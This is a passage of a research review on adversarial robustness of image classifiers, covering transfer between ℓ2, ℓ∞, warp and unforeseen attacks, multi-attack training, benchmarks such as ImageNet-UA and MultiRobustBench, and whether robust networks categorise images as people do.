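ℓ2 training carried over best. Kang and colleagues compared ℓ2 budgets from 1.2 to 19 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 16 grey levels. At each step, the ℓ2-trained network was slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate under all the others. All the attacks were targeted, so accuracy under untargeted ones would be lower.

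### Why one budget per attack is not enough

A budget of 4 means four grey levels for ℓ∞ noise but four pixels for a warp, so two attacks with the same budget aren't necessarily equally strong. The warp strength the tester picks also affects how robust a network looks, because any network looks robust to a very weak warp and none looks robust to a very strong one.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a network against ℓ2 changes of up to about 38. The network seemed to resist small warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that the protection did not carry over.

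To address this, they propose testing each attack over a range of perturbation sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on clean images. The largest size should either reduce the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produce images that confuse people.

Attack strength can still grow at different rates within two such ranges, so the team relied only on patterns that don't depend on how the budgets are matched. The result for elastic training is one such pattern, because accuracy fell under all the other types of attack, and a tester with only one warping budget would have missed it.

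### Attacks that the defender did not train for

The second study by Kang and colleagues also introduced ImageNet-UA, a test with six attacks that defenders are asked not to use in training. Three are ℓ1 changes, warping and JPEG changes. In the others, the attacker adds fog, snow or a rippled texture called Gabor noise, and optimises its shape or intensity to fool the network. For each attack, the score is

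100 · (sum of the network's accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies of networks trained against that attack)

If a network's six accuracies add up to 240% and the specialised networks' accuracies add up to 400%, its score is 60. The table gives scores for ResNet-50s on the 100 classes, with ℓ2 budgets converted to the 0 to 1 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ | Score, ℓ2 | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
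|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 grey levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 grey levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 grey levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, length 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, length 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ 8 grey levels and ℓ2 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

The network trained at 4 grey levels is 9 points more accurate on clean images than the one trained at 16 and does better against the unforeseen attacks, but it would rank lower in a test that used only ℓ∞ attacks. Training against ℓ2 changes of length 4.7 gives about the same ℓ∞ score as training at 4 grey levels and a higher average on the unforeseen attacks, but clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower.

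Even the best networks in the table score far below the specialised ones, which mostly score above 80 on the attack they were trained against. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the average by only 0.1. With larger budgets, the average reached 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ changes with either ℓ1 changes or warping gave worse results than training against ℓ1 changes or warping alone.

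ℓ2 training greatly raised the score against every unforeseen attack except fog. Fog is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but the fog there is random and fools networks much less than fog designed by an attacker, so this is only indirect evidence about ImageNet-C.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, on six tasks with little training data, and tested them on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and 11 common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best. When computing time for fine-tuning was limited, starting from an adversarially trained network worked better. Because all the networks were trained with ℓ∞ attacks, the comparison doesn't isolate how that training affects robustness to blur or fog.

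Some methods improve results on unforeseen attacks without training on attacked images. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, raised a standard ResNet-50's average on these attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised the average from 13.4 to 19.0. Both averages are well below the 50.7 from ℓ2 training, but neither method lowers clean accuracy.

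ℓp training doesn't always help against unforeseen attacks. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) used a later version of the test with 18 attacks outside the usual ℓp set. In one experiment, ℓp adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more vulnerable to these attacks. That network had only one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning, after earlier training on partly poisoned images, while Kang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs. This may explain the opposite results, though neither study tested it.

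### Noise training and rotations

Engstrom and colleagues used a grid search over rotations and shifts to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on most images. They also tested ℓ∞-trained networks on smaller images. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and shift from 26.0% to 1.2%. It lowered accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1%, but hardly changed accuracy under rotations alone. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under the worst combination from 2.8% to 6.0%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.2%.

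When Engstrom and colleagues combined ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. This suggests that the two kinds of change exploit mostly separate weaknesses.

Training directly against rotations and shifts works better, even on ImageNet. For each training image, the team drew ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss. The ResNet-50's accuracy under the grid search rose from 31.4% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. Taking a vote over several randomly transformed copies of each input raised accuracy under the search to 56%. Training took about six times as long, mainly because each image needed ten forward passes.

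Training a network on rotations does not protect it against noise. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 4/255.

### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a network against several kinds of change. Both run every attack on each training image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. "Average" training uses all the resulting images, while "worst-case" training uses only the one with the highest loss.

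The table gives accuracy against an attacker who can pick the more harmful of two kinds of change for each image. The last column shows the highest accuracy a single network could achieve if it matched the specialised networks on both kinds of change.

| Data and attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on the other attack only | Average training | Worst-case training | Limit without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
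| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 16.4% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 0.2% | 0.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Both methods are much better than training on one attack, but they fall about 5 to 9 points short of the limit. Tramèr and Boneh put the usual increase in error at 5 to 10 points.

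The networks trained on two attacks are almost as accurate against the worse attack as they are on average over both. With ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, for example, worst-case training gives 61.1% accuracy against the worse attack and 64.1% on average. The networks therefore classify most images correctly under both kinds of change or under neither, perhaps because some images are easier to classify.

At least part of the shortfall comes from training rather than from a conflict in the data. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a simple program could send them to the network trained on rotations and everything else to the ℓ∞-trained one. This combination's average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, compared with 73.0% for average training. The jointly trained networks didn't learn this rule. They also reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which suggests they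 memorised many of them.

An attacker who mixes two kinds of change on one image lowers accuracy further. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ noise and rotations fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of the MNIST network fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, much as the theory predicts for networks that are nearly linear around each image.

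### The MNIST failure

Training a network on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together failed on MNIST. The network seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

The cause was gradient masking in the first layer, which had learned to compute max(0, a·(x − 0.3)) for a pixel value x. Most MNIST pixels are black (x = 0), and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, so an ℓ∞ attack couldn't raise a black pixel far enough to have any effect. This is a real defence against ℓ∞ changes, but an ℓ2 change of length 2, the budget in this test, can turn four black pixels fully white. A gradient attack misses such a change because the slope is zero until a pixel passes 0.3. The network therefore looked robust to the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, so training didn't make it robust to stronger ones.

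Networks trained only on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks didn't learn this trick, although it would have lowered their training loss, and their robustness seems genuine. The case shows that even multi-step training can lead to gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training with gradient-free attacks or provable bounds instead, but both take a lot of computation.

### Choosing the norm at each step, and fine-tuning

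Gradient attacks for different norms take different steps. Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is (3, −1, 0.5). The steepest ℓ∞ step changes all three values by the same amount, each in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The steepest ℓ2 step changes them in proportion to the gradient, and the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the first. Changing one value at a time is very slow on a real image, so Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack changes a chosen percentage of the values, those with the largest gradients in magnitude.

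At each step of their attack, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) try the steepest move for every norm and continue with the one that raises the loss most. The attack can switch norms along the way, whereas worst-case training runs a separate attack for each norm and compares only the final images.

A network that already resists attacks in one norm can be fine-tuned to resist others, which avoids training from scratch. Croce and Hein's method briefly trains such a network on attacks sampled from ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It leaves out ℓ2 attacks because a network that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks largely resists ℓ2 attacks in practice. Sampling one attack at a time also takes less computation than running all of them on every image.

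### Perceptual distance as the allowed set

A defender could also replace the list of attacks with one broader set that contains every image close to the original by a perceptual measure. The usual measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network computes for two images, and so matches human judgement better than an ℓp norm does. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) trained networks against attacks within a given LPIPS distance. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on defences against unforeseen attacks, these networks also resist ℓp, spatial and colour changes they were not trained on.

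The method lowers clean accuracy considerably. *Position* reports a robust accuracy of 71.6% for the best such network on CIFAR-10, but this is probably its clean accuracy, since *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) lists a clean accuracy of 71.58% for what appears to be the same network. LPIPS also depends on a network's own features, so it isn't the perfect similarity measure that would solve the problem.

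### Results across 180 attacks

MultiRobustBench compares 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including ℓp changes, colour shifts, warps, JPEG changes and LPIPS attacks. For each attack, Dai and colleagues divide a network's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, then multiply by 100. None of the 16 was trained on all the attacks.

A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra data had the best average score, 67.8. A network trained only on ℓ2 changes, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.4 but had higher clean accuracy (91.8% compared with 88.9%). This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding on ImageNet that ℓ2 training alone is hard to beat.

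Each network's lowest score came from the attack it handled worst, and the highest of these lowest scores was only 3.3, for a network trained with LPIPS attacks that had 72.5% clean accuracy. Every network therefore had at least one attack that left it with less than the 10% accuracy of random guessing. The range includes strong versions of each attack, so the result doesn't mean that barely visible changes always succeed. But because scores are divided by a specialised network's accuracy, a score isn't low just because an attack is hard for every network.

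Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best score was 38.5 against elastic warps and 50.4 against the smooth warps of Xiao and colleagues, and neither came from a network with one of the three highest average scores. Longer training with LPIPS attacks raised the average but lowered the worst score because it weakened the network against elastic warps. Smaller ResNets generally did better than larger ones, although larger ones usually do better against a single ℓp attack. Extra data raised the best average to 69.1 but hardly changed the worst score.

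The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on ImageNet would take too much computation. The 18-attack ImageNet test also took too much computation to run in full, so its designers ran only eight attacks at three strengths. More recently, Talluri reported a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks.

### Proofs for several norms, and adapting later

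The trade-off also affects provable robustness. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* tested CIFAR-10 networks that had received certified training for a single norm. A network trained for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 was certified as robust to ℓ2 changes of length 0.5 on only 6.0% of images. A network trained for those ℓ2 changes was not certified as robust to the ℓ∞ changes on any image.

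The paper adapts average, worst-case and random training to provable bounds. It also adds a step that brings the bounds for the two norms closer together on images the network already provably gets right. This raised the share of images with proofs for both norms and improved provable resistance to some rotations, shifts and patches. The paper reports figures of 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on TinyImageNet, but describes them as final levels in one place and as maximum gains in another. It doesn't include tests on full ImageNet.

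Another option is to update the network when a new attack appears. Talluri describes one such method, continual robust training (Dai and colleagues, 2025), which trains on the new attack and adds a penalty on the logits to preserve resistance to older ones. In tests on over 100 combinations of attacks, the method retained more of the earlier robustness. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and a network remains exposed to a new attack until its owner has recognised the attack and retrained the network.

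### Robust networks compared with people

A broader test is whether robust networks and people sort images into the same categories. The 2026 study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, described earlier, tested this with pictures that split pairs of robust ImageNet networks. The researchers made them in three steps:

1. They chose two of four networks and two of eight classes, for example "lion" for one network and "race car" for the other.
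2. They adjusted the input of an image generator until each network gave its assigned class a high probability. The search used only the networks' outputs, so hidden gradients couldn't affect it.
3. They repeated the search at least eight times for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement.

Ten people judged each image. The majority choice of nine of them matched the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but each network agreed with people only about half the time on images made so that it and another network would disagree. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so unclear images can't explain the low agreement.

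The selection of images forced the four networks' average agreement with people to be 50%, but an individual network could still have done much better. In simulations where people judged like one of the networks, that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other three agreed less often as a result. The result is therefore good evidence that none of the four is much closer to people than the others on such images.

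The researchers deliberately searched for extreme disagreements, so the comparison doesn't show that robust networks disagree with people on half of all photographs. It also doesn't contradict the networks' measured robust accuracy, which applies to photographs altered by at most 4 grey levels. Adversarial training controls the labels only close to the training images, and the pictures in the comparison can lie far from them. Because all the networks compared were adversarially trained, the results don't show whether such training makes a network agree with people more or less.

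Images made to split two other networks give a fairer comparison, because the average agreement is not forced to 50%. On these images, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The seventeen robust networks that were not used to make the images agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time on the full set, well below the roughly 86% for the majority choice of other people. These figures may be lower than they would be for ordinary pictures, since an image that misleads one robust network may mislead others with similar training. Among the seventeen, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, although with so few networks only a strong relationship would have been detectable.
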